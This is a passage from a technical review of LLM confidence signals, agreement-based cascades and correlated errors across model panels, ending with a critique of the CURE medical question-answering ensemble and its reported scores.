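Agreement among samples is an attractive signal because it needs only text, but it measures how often the model repeats itself. In July 2026, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well agreement predicts correctness. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer-science course ran three OpenAI models from 2025 (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano) on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each participant drew 50 samples per question under each condition, for a total of 265,000.

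Ding compared agreement with whether the most common answer was right. The rank correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but it ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA, an agreement threshold of 80% would have had these effects:

| Model | Error rate on all questions | Share with at least 80% agreement | Error rate on those |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
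| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

For GPT-4.1, the gate would have passed about three quarters of the answers and reduced the error rate by only 4 points. The largest model's repeated answers agreed most often, but it was no more accurate than mini. Because the course data lacked a single prompt and recorded model versions, Ding repeated the comparison with both on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 again had higher average agreement, 89% against 82% for mini, but both models scored 48%.

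Many of these confident errors recurred. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every participant who ran GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with at least 80% agreement. Some of the agreement depended on the order of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer in every order on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. A few recurring errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which would make the models look worse than they were.

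Ding also simulated a cascade that moved from cheaper to more expensive models when agreement was low. Its accuracy peaked at 36%, compared with 34% for random escalation, 33% for always using GPT-4.1 and 40% for always using mini. The paper labels these figures as GPQA results, but they match averages over both benchmarks. The agreement signal beat random selection, but the cascade did worse than mini alone, mainly because it sent difficult questions to a model that was no better than mini.

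Other signals did not clearly do better. On 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini, the correlation with correctness was 0.31 for self-consistency, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, the differences could easily be due to chance. Stated confidence was usable for only 39 of the 50 questions because the program couldn't extract a number from the other 11 replies.

A smaller check with Claude models found a similar pattern. On 48 GPQA questions with ten samples each, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples for 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate overall, at 63% against 58%, and 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Its correlation of 0.74 was higher than any in the main study. The two companies' models also made some of the same errors, which is a problem for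 a panel that relies on agreement.

### Free signals and trained ones

A gate trained on labelled questions isn't necessarily better than a signal the model already produces with its answer. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, May 2026) compared the two on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The signal was the average log-probability of the answer. The gate was a classifier trained on 1,000 labelled questions to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly.

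| Average AUROC over three models | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average log-probability | 68% | 78% |
| Classifier trained on MMLU-Pro questions | 66% | 55% |

The classifier did about as well on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark it was trained on, but little better than guessing on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. Nguyen argues that the classifier had learned which MMLU-Pro topics were easy, whereas log-probability reflects how the model produced each answer.

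This does not rule out trained probes in general. The classifier had no access to the language model's internals, while the probe that Chen, Chen and Yen trained used the model's activations. Their probe also had trouble with new questions, but it could still pick out easier ones. When they moved it from MMLU to GPQA, it let the 8B model keep only 21 of 448 questions. The model could answer 14 of those 21 (67%), compared with 32% of the whole set. But the probe passed on so many questions that the cascade saved only 4% of the compute.

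Nguyen and Ding report different results for self-consistency, but they measured it differently. Nguyen compared just two answers by the words they shared, and got an AUROC of only 50% to 60% on MMLU-Pro, well below log-probability. Word overlap is a poor measure of agreement because two differently worded explanations can reach the same answer. Ding counted the final answers in 50 samples, and found self-consistency at least as good as the alternatives.

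Nguyen also found that combining signals did not help. On Qwen2.5-7B, log-probability alone had an AUROC of 71%, but a plain average of all the signals had 52% because the weak signals diluted the log-probability.

Even the best signal helped little when the gate escalated few questions. Sending the least confident fifth of MMLU-Pro questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised average accuracy from 35.8% to 45.3%. Claude scored 78.7% on the whole set, so sending a random fifth would have raised accuracy to about 44.4%, which means nearly all of the improvement came from Claude being the better model. When the gate escalated 60% of questions, its advantage over a random gate grew to about 3.6 percentage points.

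### Token entropy in small models

Mudgal reported in September 2026 that token entropy does not help tell right answers from wrong ones in models below 3 billion parameters. In 32 of 35 combinations of models and datasets, the average entropy was below 0.01 bits, and it was the same for right and wrong answers. Semantic entropy over five samples worked better. When Mudgal used it to decide which questions to pass from SmolLM2 360M to the ten times larger Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy rose by an average of 26 points.

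The finding about token entropy is doubtful. In the example where the samples were D, A, B, D and C, the model had first answered "D" with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. If D had a probability near 1, nearly every sample should have been D, so the entropy may not describe the distribution from which the samples came. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, another 2026 study, found usable information in the token probabilities of some of the same small models. It compared the scores of the option letters directly, without letting the model write anything, and the margins of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B helped choose which questions to escalate on two of three tasks.

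The size of Mudgal's gains is also uncertain. Each result rests on 20 to 50 questions, and some small models scored between 0% and 8% on WinoGrande, where guessing between the two options would give 50%. The program probably failed to find an answer in many of their replies, so part of the gain may come from the larger model following the requested format. The comparison also didn't include a gate that escalated questions at random. Gemma 3 1B's failure does fit Ding's results, though. It gave the same wrong answers in sample after sample, so its semantic entropy stayed near zero, too low to trigger escalation.

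### Differences between tasks and languages

A signal that works on one task can fail on another with the same models. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, from October 2026, tested the margin between the top two options as a gate in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The researchers paired a small model (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) with a larger one (3 to 4 billion) from each of three families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, and collected 42,288 predictions.

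Their measure of the gate is stricter than the usual AUROC. It is the chance that the margin is lower on a question where the larger model corrects the small one than on a question where it doesn't. A low margin on a question that both models get wrong therefore doesn't raise the score.

| Task | AUC for corrected errors | Gain over a random gate, half of questions escalated |
| --- | --- | --- |
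| SIB-200 (topic classification) | 0.705 | 2.5 to 5.6 points |
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 0.612 | 1.4 to 4.7 points |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite (knowledge and reasoning) | 0.510 | −1.0 to 1.1 points |

On MMLU-ProX-Lite, the small models were often confidently wrong, with error rates of 63% to 86% even on the fifth of questions with the highest margins. The larger models could have corrected the small models' answers to 15% to 18% of the questions, but those questions were no more common among the low-margin answers than elsewhere. Finding such questions is harder than the task in Nguyen's test, which was only to separate right from wrong answers by log-probability on a similar benchmark.

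A single threshold for all languages also sent questions to the larger model more often in some languages than in others. When half of all questions were escalated, the gap between the most and least escalated languages reached 30 percentage points, for Qwen3 on Belebele. English was the least escalated language in five of nine settings, with an average rate of 44%.

An equal quota removed the gap in escalation by ranking the questions within each language and sending the same share of each to the larger model. Overall accuracy did not change detectably in seven of the nine settings. Average accuracy in English rose from 61.1% to 62.5%, while the other three languages lost 0.3 to 0.6 points. The quota did not consistently reduce the differences in final accuracy between languages.

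### Measurements on models from 2026

Stated confidence has become more useful in the strongest models, but not in every new model. In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.188. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models tested, had the worst score at 0.367.

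A model can also state high confidence in a wrong answer. In September 2026, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* examined question-answering agents built on models from six companies. The agents stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 120 of 167 wrong answers, or 72%. The share fell to about 50% under a revised scoring that accepted more answers as right. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers between 90 and 100, which leaves little range for setting a gate's threshold, while Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale.

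*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, October 2026) is the most recent medical test and compared nine model set-ups. It used 172 Spanish exam questions and 52 difficult case descriptions, each with a list of up to 18 possible diagnoses, and applied the same threshold of 0.90 to every model. GPT-6 Sol wrote its probabilities as text. Jev and GPT-6 Luna ran as decision models, which return a probability for each listed option instead of writing an answer.

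| Model | Exam answers that pass | Accuracy of those | Case answers that pass | Accuracy of those |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99% | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna (English exam) | 74% | 100% | 42% | 95.5% |
| Jev (English exam) | 77% | 98.5% | 25% | 84.6% |

On the exam, GPT-6 Sol made only one error, so a panel would have had almost nothing to correct. On the cases, its stated confidence worked well as a gate. All 23 answers that passed were correct, and the other 29 contained all 12 errors. This separation is much better than Ding found for GPT-4.1, but the two studies used different signals and questions. Because only 23 answers passed, the true accuracy of accepted answers could be as low as 86%. Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B, two small models that also stated their probabilities, separated right from wrong answers poorly on both the exam and the cases.

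Jev's results show why a threshold may not carry over from one set of questions to another, even within one medical specialty. Its confidence matched its accuracy on the exam, but on the cases it averaged 66% confidence and 50% accuracy. On the cases, the same threshold let through errors at about ten times the exam rate.

None of these probabilities allows for the correct answer being missing from the list. In 18 further cases, the correct diagnosis was not listed, yet six of the nine set-ups gave at least one answer a probability of 0.90 or more. Adding "None of the above" as an option helped little. GPT-6 Luna chose it in 4 of the 18 cases, and GPT-6 Sol never chose it.

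## What does agreement between models show, and how often are they wrong together?

Agreement between different models should be stronger evidence that an answer is right than agreement among samples from one model. How much stronger depends on how often the models get the same questions wrong and whether they give the same wrong answer.

### Agreement as the gate

Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, replaced the single primary model with a small panel of cheap ones. Their cascade arranges models in tiers, from the cheapest to the most expensive, and needs no training:

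1. Every model in the cheapest tier answers the question.
2. The system finds the most common answer and its vote share, which is the number of models that gave it divided by the number in the tier.
3. If the vote share is above a threshold, the system returns that answer and stops.
4. If not, the next tier answers the question and the system repeats the check. The last tier's answer is final.

In one test, the cheapest tier had three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters each, the next had three with 27 to 72 billion, and the last had only Llama 3.1 405B. With three models in a tier, the system has only two useful thresholds, accepting an answer when two agree or only when all three do.

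Kolawole and colleagues call a threshold safe if the gate rarely lets a wrong answer through:

P(vote share ≥ threshold and answer wrong) ≤ *ε*

The cascade's error rate then exceeds the large model's by at most *ε*, because every error is either a wrong answer that passed the gate or a mistake by the large model. *ε* is a share of all questions, not just the accepted ones, so if the gate accepts 60% of questions and 5% of those answers are wrong, *ε* is 3%. The definition doesn't guarantee that a safe threshold exists, so the designer has to look for one on a small set of held-out questions.

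If one small model costs *c*, the formula for the cost of a panel of *k* such models is

*c* × *k*^(1 − *ρ*)

where *ρ* is the degree to which they run in parallel. Three models cost 3*c* if they run one after another (*ρ* = 0), 1.73*c* at *ρ* = 0.5 and *c* if they run fully in parallel (*ρ* = 1). The average cost of a two-tier cascade, as a fraction of the large model's cost, is *γk*^(1 − *ρ*) + *D*, where *γ* is the cost of one small model relative to the large one and *D* is, as before, the share of questions escalated. (The paper's own version of this second formula has *k*^*ρ*, which contradicts the first.) Suppose three small models run in sequence and 30% of questions go on to the large model. If each small model costs a twenty-fifth as much as the large one, the cascade costs 42% as much as always using the large model. If each costs a fifth as much, the figure is 90%.

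Running models in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the cost under per-token pricing. At the prices in the three-tier test, the first tier costs $0.58 per million tokens, the second $2.58 and the 405B model $5.00. Sending a question through all three therefore costs $8.16 per million tokens, 63% more than sending it straight to the 405B model.

The reported savings vary with the setting. Running the small models on the user's own device cut communication costs by a factor of up to 14. Spreading the tiers over cheap and expensive processors cut rental costs at least threefold for image tasks, but only by 10% to 30% for language tasks. With commercial language models, the comparison was with earlier cascades such as FrugalGPT rather than a single model, and the average price was 2 to 25 times lower at similar accuracy.

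*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) gives a quick test of whether such a gate can save money. If the gate needs *k* small-model calls on every question and escalates a fraction *D* of questions to the large model, the large model must cost more than *k*/(1 − *D*) times as much as the small one. With 30% escalation, that is 4.3 times for three calls and 14.3 times for ten. The second figure is more than the roughly twelvefold difference in size between two of the models they tested.

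They also checked whether disagreement reveals anything beyond how hard a question looks, using the semantic entropy of one small model's samples as the signal. On GSM8K, it had an AUROC of 87% for finding errors and beat random escalation by up to nine points. It also seemed to work well on a set of synthetic sums, but multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations worked just as well and needed no model calls. The same check would be worth running on agreement between models.

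### Agreement in free text

Vote shares work only when any two answers can be counted as either the same or different. Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, extended the method to summaries, translations and other free text by measuring how similar the answers are. Each answer's score is its average similarity to the others, and the highest score is the confidence signal. If that score clears the threshold, the system returns the highest-scoring answer.

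Suppose three models write answers A, B and C, with similarities of 0.9 between A and B, 0.4 between A and C, and 0.5 between B and C. Each answer's score is its average similarity to the other two, which gives 0.65 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.45 for C. With a threshold of 0.60 the system returns B, and with a threshold of 0.80 it escalates. The similarity measure can be a simple count of shared phrases or a trained model that compares meanings. Either could miss a small difference that matters, such as a different dose in two otherwise identical prescriptions.

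The researchers compared cascades of small models with Llama 3.1 70B, at 40% of its computing cost.

| Task | Semantic agreement | Best token-probability cascade | Llama 3.1 70B alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD (answers found in a passage) | 84.3% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| TriviaQA (answers from memory) | 75.0% | 77.6% | 80.7% |
| French–English translation (similarity to a reference) | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
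| News summaries (overlap with a reference) | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |

Agreement did worse than token probabilities only on TriviaQA, where answers are short and the models have to know the fact. Pishehvar and colleagues had a different problem on PopQA, another test of factual memory. Their small and large models both lacked the knowledge, so escalation itself was the wrong fix.

### What a vote gains, and how correlation removes it

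If three models are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. A majority vote is therefore right on 89.6%, which removes almost half of the errors. Five such models would reach 94.2% and nine would reach 98.0%.

Suppose that some questions are hard for every model. Each model is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the questions but only 40% of the time on the rest, which still averages 80%. Each question has only two options, so models that are wrong give the same answer. A majority vote is then right 84.8% of the time with three models, 85.7% with five and 85.3% with nine. As the number of models grows without limit, accuracy would fall back to 80%, because the majority would be right on every easy question and wrong on every hard one. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally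 that as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of situations in which a typical member is right less than half the time.

The usual measure of this dependence is the correlation *φ* between two models' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models are wrong on exactly the same questions. In the example it is 0.25. Statisticians convert the average correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

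*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*)

Three models with a correlation of 0.25 count as two independent votes, and a panel of any size with that correlation counts as at most four (1/0.25).

Different models' errors are often correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and an answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where the errors were independent, the majority was right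 on about 94%. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9%). On another 22 pairs, all nine were wrong but split between the two wrong labels. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree.

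Other studies of models that grade or label text found similar dependence. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel still outperformed each of its members, which shows that a panel can help even when it is worth few independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent votes, and varying the family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

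### Choosing the same wrong answer

When a question has more than two options, models that are wrong may still disagree, and a gate can detect that. It is more dangerous when they choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on two public leaderboards. One had 71 models answering 14,042 four-option questions, and the other had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

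| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | Expected from random choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helm (71 models) | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace (349 models) | 42% | 13% |

A vote catches fewer errors when models tend to choose the same wrong answer. In the example of three independent models, exactly two are wrong on 9.6% of questions. If those two each choose at random from three wrong answers, a wrong answer wins the vote on 3.2% of questions, and all three models disagree on the other 6.4%. If they choose the same wrong answer at the Helm rate, a wrong answer wins on 5.8%.

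Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs, by 2 points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where the regression predicts about 13 points more agreement if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 5 on HuggingFace. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

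The effect of accuracy has at least two possible explanations. Better models may be converging on the same misconceptions. They also make fewer careless mistakes, so a larger share of their remaining "errors" may come from questions where the answer key is wrong and every good model picks the same option. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) offers some support for the second explanation. When two of its three vision-language models were both wrong, they chose the same option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% expected by chance. On 8.9% of the 1,500 questions in MMStar, a test about images, every model with a readable answer chose the same option and the key gave another. People have found labelling errors in MMStar at about the same rate, though agreement alone can't show that any particular key is wrong.

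Liu calls the share of questions on which the whole panel gives the same wrong answer the shared-error floor, because no gate based on agreement can detect those errors. The floor equals the chance that all *M* models are wrong, multiplied by *s*^*M*, where *s* is the chance that a wrong model picks the one wrong answer that models tend to share. In the example with easy and hard questions, all three models are wrong on 4.4% of questions. If *s* is 0.77, two wrong models give the same answer about 60% of the time, as on Helm, and three do so 46% of the time, which puts the floor at 2% of questions. Since all three models are right on 59.6% of questions, about one unanimous answer in thirty would be wrong.

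Liu measured the floor for a panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. It was 0% on AIME, 0.4% on MATH-500 (a 500-problem subset of MATH), 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro. Some of the apparent shared errors on GPQA and MMLU-Pro may come from Liu's prompts or grading. The panel's consensus was right on only 37% of GPQA questions, while Ding measured 63% accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone on a sample of them.

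### Is it better to pick different models or more accurate ones?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separated the two reasons why a pair of models can accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* now stands for the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

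*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second comes from the correlation between the models' errors. If the error rates are 10% and 5%, models that err independently are both wrong on 0.5% of false claims. The maximum is 5%, when the weaker model makes every mistake the better one makes. At a correlation of 0.25, both are wrong on 2.1%, so the models would disagree on 57% of the better model's errors.

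The researchers tested 15 open models, from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets of true and false claims. With one type of probe on the models' activations, choosing models from different families reduced the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. About half of the shared errors would have occurred even if the models were independent, because each was wrong so often. The rate varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. This fits the small company effect that Kim and colleagues found, and suggests that a designer should measure the shared errors of the actual models instead of relying on which companies made them.

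Researchers can find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of contradictory claims, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. The check gives only a minimum, because it misses cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. On one dataset, typically 37% of the claims that a pair of models both accepted were false, but the check could prove only 11%.

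Choosing models carefully can still reduce shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared how 38 models wrote by compressing their responses to 100 open-ended prompts. Two responses that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. After correcting for length and the mix of characters, Tieman and Markou found that models with less similar writing were less likely to give the same wrong answers. The association was modest but held in all ten benchmark families. Differences in meaning between the responses did not predict shared wrong answers once the researchers accounted for the compression measure.

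They then used it to choose panels of five models, which gave an answer only when at least three members agreed. These panels gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels, and slightly more right ones. The method needs no labelled questions, but the reduction in wrong answers is much smaller than it would be if the models' errors were independent.

### The all-wrong ceiling

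The all-wrong rate *β* is the share of questions that every model in the pool gets wrong. It limits any scheme that returns one member's answer, whether by routing, cascading or voting:

- On a question that every member gets wrong, whichever answer the scheme returns is wrong.
- The scheme is therefore wrong on at least a share *β* of questions, and its accuracy is at most 1 − *β*.

Such a scheme can therefore beat the best single model by at most that model's error rate minus *β*. A final reasoner that writes its own answer can exceed this limit because it may reach an answer that no peer gave.

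Pairwise correlation does not determine *β*, because it measures only how often two models fail together. The table shows three invented panels. In each, every model is 80% accurate and every pair is wrong together on 8% of questions, so every pairwise correlation is 0.25. The middle column is the earlier example with easy and hard questions.

| Share of questions | Never all wrong | Easy and hard questions | Joint errors always include all three |
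| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three right | 64% | 59.6% | 56% |
| One wrong | 12% | 25.2% | 36% |
| Two wrong | 24% | 10.8% | 0% |
| All three wrong | 0% | 4.4% | 8% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 76% | 84.8% | 92% |
| Ceiling for any selection | 100% | 95.6% | 92% |

The panel with the highest ceiling has the least accurate vote. Its models are never all wrong, but on 24% of questions two wrong models outvote the right one. In the last column, the vote is more accurate than it would be with independent errors, because whenever any model is wrong, either all three are wrong or only one is, and the other two outvote it. Correlation alone also doesn't determine how accurate a very large panel would be. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the minimum error of such a panel when questions vary smoothly in difficulty rather than being either easy or hard. For 80%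 accuracy and an error correlation of 0.25, its formula gives about 10%, half of the 20% in the earlier example.

### The 67-model study and its correction

Finding *β* requires grading all the models on the same questions and counting those that every model missed. Chen did this with up to 67 models from 21 providers in *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026). In the first version, published in June 2026, Chen reported that all-wrong questions were fairly common in mathematics, programming and science questions without answer options. In September, Chen published an audit that overturned this finding.

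| Benchmark | All-wrong questions, June | After the September audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| MATH-Hard | 13 of 298 | 0 |
| Competition programming | 5 of 63 | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond without options | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| GPQA Diamond with options | 0 of 130 | 0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

Of the 17 MATH-500 cases, 16 were grading defects and one was a truncated answer. For example, the grading program could not match any response to the reference answer "x=5". Most of the ten GPQA cases were questions that nobody could answer without seeing the options. Of the 54 that remained, none was answered wrongly by every model, although four were under the strictest rule, which required all five grading models to accept an answer. Independent graders judged the one remaining MMLU-Pro question ambiguous.

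Questions that every model gets wrong are good ones to check for faults in the test itself. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an expert review of physics benchmarks, sorts apparent failures into model errors, grader errors (the grading program rejects a correct answer) and benchmark errors (the question or its reference solution is defective). By that classification, the 16 defects in MATH-500 were not model errors.

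The audit removes the evidence for two of Chen's June conclusions, that shared blind spots noticeably limit the benefit of combining models in mathematics and programming, and that removing the answer options from science questions creates such blind spots. The proof of the ceiling and the point about pairwise correlation still stand. It is less clear whether the June routing results hold. A router trained on question text captured only about 9% of the gain available from perfect selection, with a margin of error that included zero, and a cascade from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.8 beat random escalation by 11 points. The September update restates neither result. Regrading raised the best model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 83.6% to 98.8%, so any figure that relied on the old grades needs recalculating.

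Finding no shared failures also doesn't prove that they never happen. With none in 330 questions, the true rate could still be about 1%, and with none in 54 it could be over 6%. A pool of dozens of models is also much more likely to contain one right answer than a panel of three or four. On multiple-choice questions, that answer could be a lucky guess. If 20 models guessed among four options, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time. The test without options is more informative because a lucky guess is much less likely.

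Chen's revised conclusion is that the main difficulty is knowing which model to trust on each question. On MATH-500, perfect selection would add only 1.2 points to the best model's score. On GPQA Diamond, it would have added 15 points in the June results, because the best of 52 models scored 84.6% and every question was answered correctly by at least one model. But the candidate answers alone don't show which model is right, and a vote picks the right answer only when it is also the most popular one.

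## How does a complete system work, and what did it gain?

CURE (Confidence-driven Unified Reasoning Ensemble) has all three parts of a gated system. Elshaer and Rashed released it as a preprint in October 2025, and a journal published it that November. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct is both the primary model and the final reasoner. The two peers are Phi-4 14B and what the paper calls "Gemma 2 12B". Google released Gemma 2 only with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the 12-billion size belongs to Gemma 3. All three models are general-purpose, without extra medical training.

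### One question in CURE

1. Qwen reads the question and the options and replies "Sure" or "Not Sure", without answering.
2. If the reply is "Sure", a second call asks Qwen for its answer, which is final.
3. If the reply is "Not Sure", Phi-4 and Gemma each choose an option separately.
4. Qwen reads the question again along with the two choices, reasons step by step and gives the final answer.

The first prompt casts Qwen as a medical expert and asks whether it knows enough to answer correctly. Qwen should reply "Sure" only if it understands the question and is highly certain of the answer. The second prompt lists the letter that each of two agents chose and instructs Qwen to combine their answers. Qwen must give 200 to 300 words of reasoning, a final answer and confidence scores that add up to 100.

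For the patient with painful urination, Qwen might reply "Not Sure", while Phi-4 might choose chlamydia and Gemma might choose tuberculosis. Qwen would then see their two answer letters but not their reasons.

Because the gate's signal is a single word, there is no threshold to tune. The signal also comes before Qwen attempts the question, so the gate can't use any information from the attempt. Elshaer and Rashed report that 70% to 80% of questions passed as high-confidence, but not how many of those were answered correctly, so the selective risk is unknown.

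According to the paper, the second prompt describes the candidates to Qwen as potentially correct answers from other knowledge sources, but the printed template has no such statement. The template also allows only "A" or "B" as the final answer, which suits a yes/no question but not an exam question with four options. If A and B stand for the two peers' choices, Qwen can't return an answer that neither peer gave, so the system will be wrong whenever both peers are.

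### How large was the gain?

Elshaer and Rashed tested CURE on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. They report different scores for Qwen alone in the main results and in the ablation study (which removes parts of the system to see what each contributes), and they don't explain the difference.

| Dataset | CURE | Qwen alone, main results | Gain | Qwen alone, ablation | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
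| MedQA | 74.1% | 72.0% | 2.1 | 73.0% | 1.1 |
| MedMCQA | 78.0% | 76.5% | 1.5 | 70.3% | 7.7 |
| PubMedQA | 95.0% | 94.8% | 0.2 | 93.0% | 2.0 |
| Average | 82.4% | 81.1% | 1.3 | 78.8% | 3.6 |

The paper's conclusion uses the larger average gain, 3.6 points.

Most of these gains are small for a test of this size. The standard error of an accuracy *a* measured on *n* questions is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*), which is 1.4 points for CURE on MedQA. The 95% margin is therefore about 2.7 points either way, or about 3.9 points for the difference between two scores from separate samples. Only the 7.7-point gain on MedMCQA is clearly larger than its margin.

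If both systems answered the same 1,000 questions, the comparison is more precise, because only the questions where they differ matter. For *b* beneficial and *h* harmful revisions, the gain is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if (*b* − *h*)²/(*b* + *h*) is above about 3.84. The 2.1-point gain on MedQA means *b* − *h* is 21, so it would be significant with 60 beneficial and 39 harmful revisions but not with 80 and 59. The paper doesn't report these counts. The 0.2-point gain on PubMedQA is a net change of two answers and could easily be due to chance.

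The 7.7-point gain is hard to reconcile with the share of questions escalated. It amounts to 77 more correct answers, all of which must come from the 200 to 300 questions that the gate escalated. Accuracy on those questions would have to rise by at least 26 points.

### The PubMedQA score

CURE's best-looking result is 95.0% on PubMedQA, which the paper treats as a yes/no test. But 11% of the expert-labelled answers are "maybe", so a system that answers only yes or no could score at most 89% on them. Either the questions came from outside the expert-labelled set, or the paper describes the format incorrectly.

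One possible source is a much larger set of 211,300 questions that Jin and colleagues generated automatically for training. They turned article titles that make a statement into questions, and labelled each one "no" if the title contained a negation and "yes" otherwise. The answer is "yes" for 92.8% of these questions, so always answering "yes" would score about 93%. That would explain why an older model, Vicuna-13B, scores 93.2% on PubMedQA in Elshaer and Rashed's comparison table but only 24.1% on MedQA and 26.1% on MedMCQA, which is close to guessing.

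The paper claims that CURE has the highest average in that table, but this depends on comparing this yes/no score with three-way scores, such as 78.5% for Google's Med-PaLM 2. On the two exam sets alone, five other entries have a higher average than CURE. The table also lists Med-PaLM 2 twice, with MedQA scores of 86.5% and 67.6%.

### Did the final reasoner help?

The paper also gives a score for each peer and for the final reasoner, which it calls the Agent.

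| Dataset | Phi-4 | Gemma | Final reasoner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | 26.4% | 23.2% | 28.5% |
| MedMCQA | 28.9% | 27.7% | 26.0% |
| PubMedQA | 61.5% | 48.1% | 47.0% |

Elshaer and Rashed describe these figures as accuracy that each component "added", but they can't be additions to Qwen's accuracy, since 72.0% plus 28.5% is more than 100%. They may be accuracies on the escalated questions. If so, the final reasoner did worse than both peers on MedMCQA and PubMedQA, and slightly better than both on MedQA. On the first two datasets, returning Phi-4's answer unchanged would have been more accurate and used less compute.

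This reading conflicts with other figures in the paper, though. CURE made 50 errors on PubMedQA, so if the final reasoner got 53% of the escalated questions wrong, the gate escalated at most 94 questions, or 9%, but the paper reports 20% to 30%. On MedMCQA, the reading fits the lower baseline of 70.3% only if the gate escalated about 297 questions and these were almost exactly the ones Qwen would have got wrong, but no real gate is that accurate. The higher baseline of 76.5% doesn't have this problem.

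So either the component scores measure something else or some of the other figures are wrong. Elshaer and Rashed repeat the headline scores of 0.95 on PubMedQA and 0.78 on MedMCQA in the abstract of the journal version.

### The comparisons that are missing

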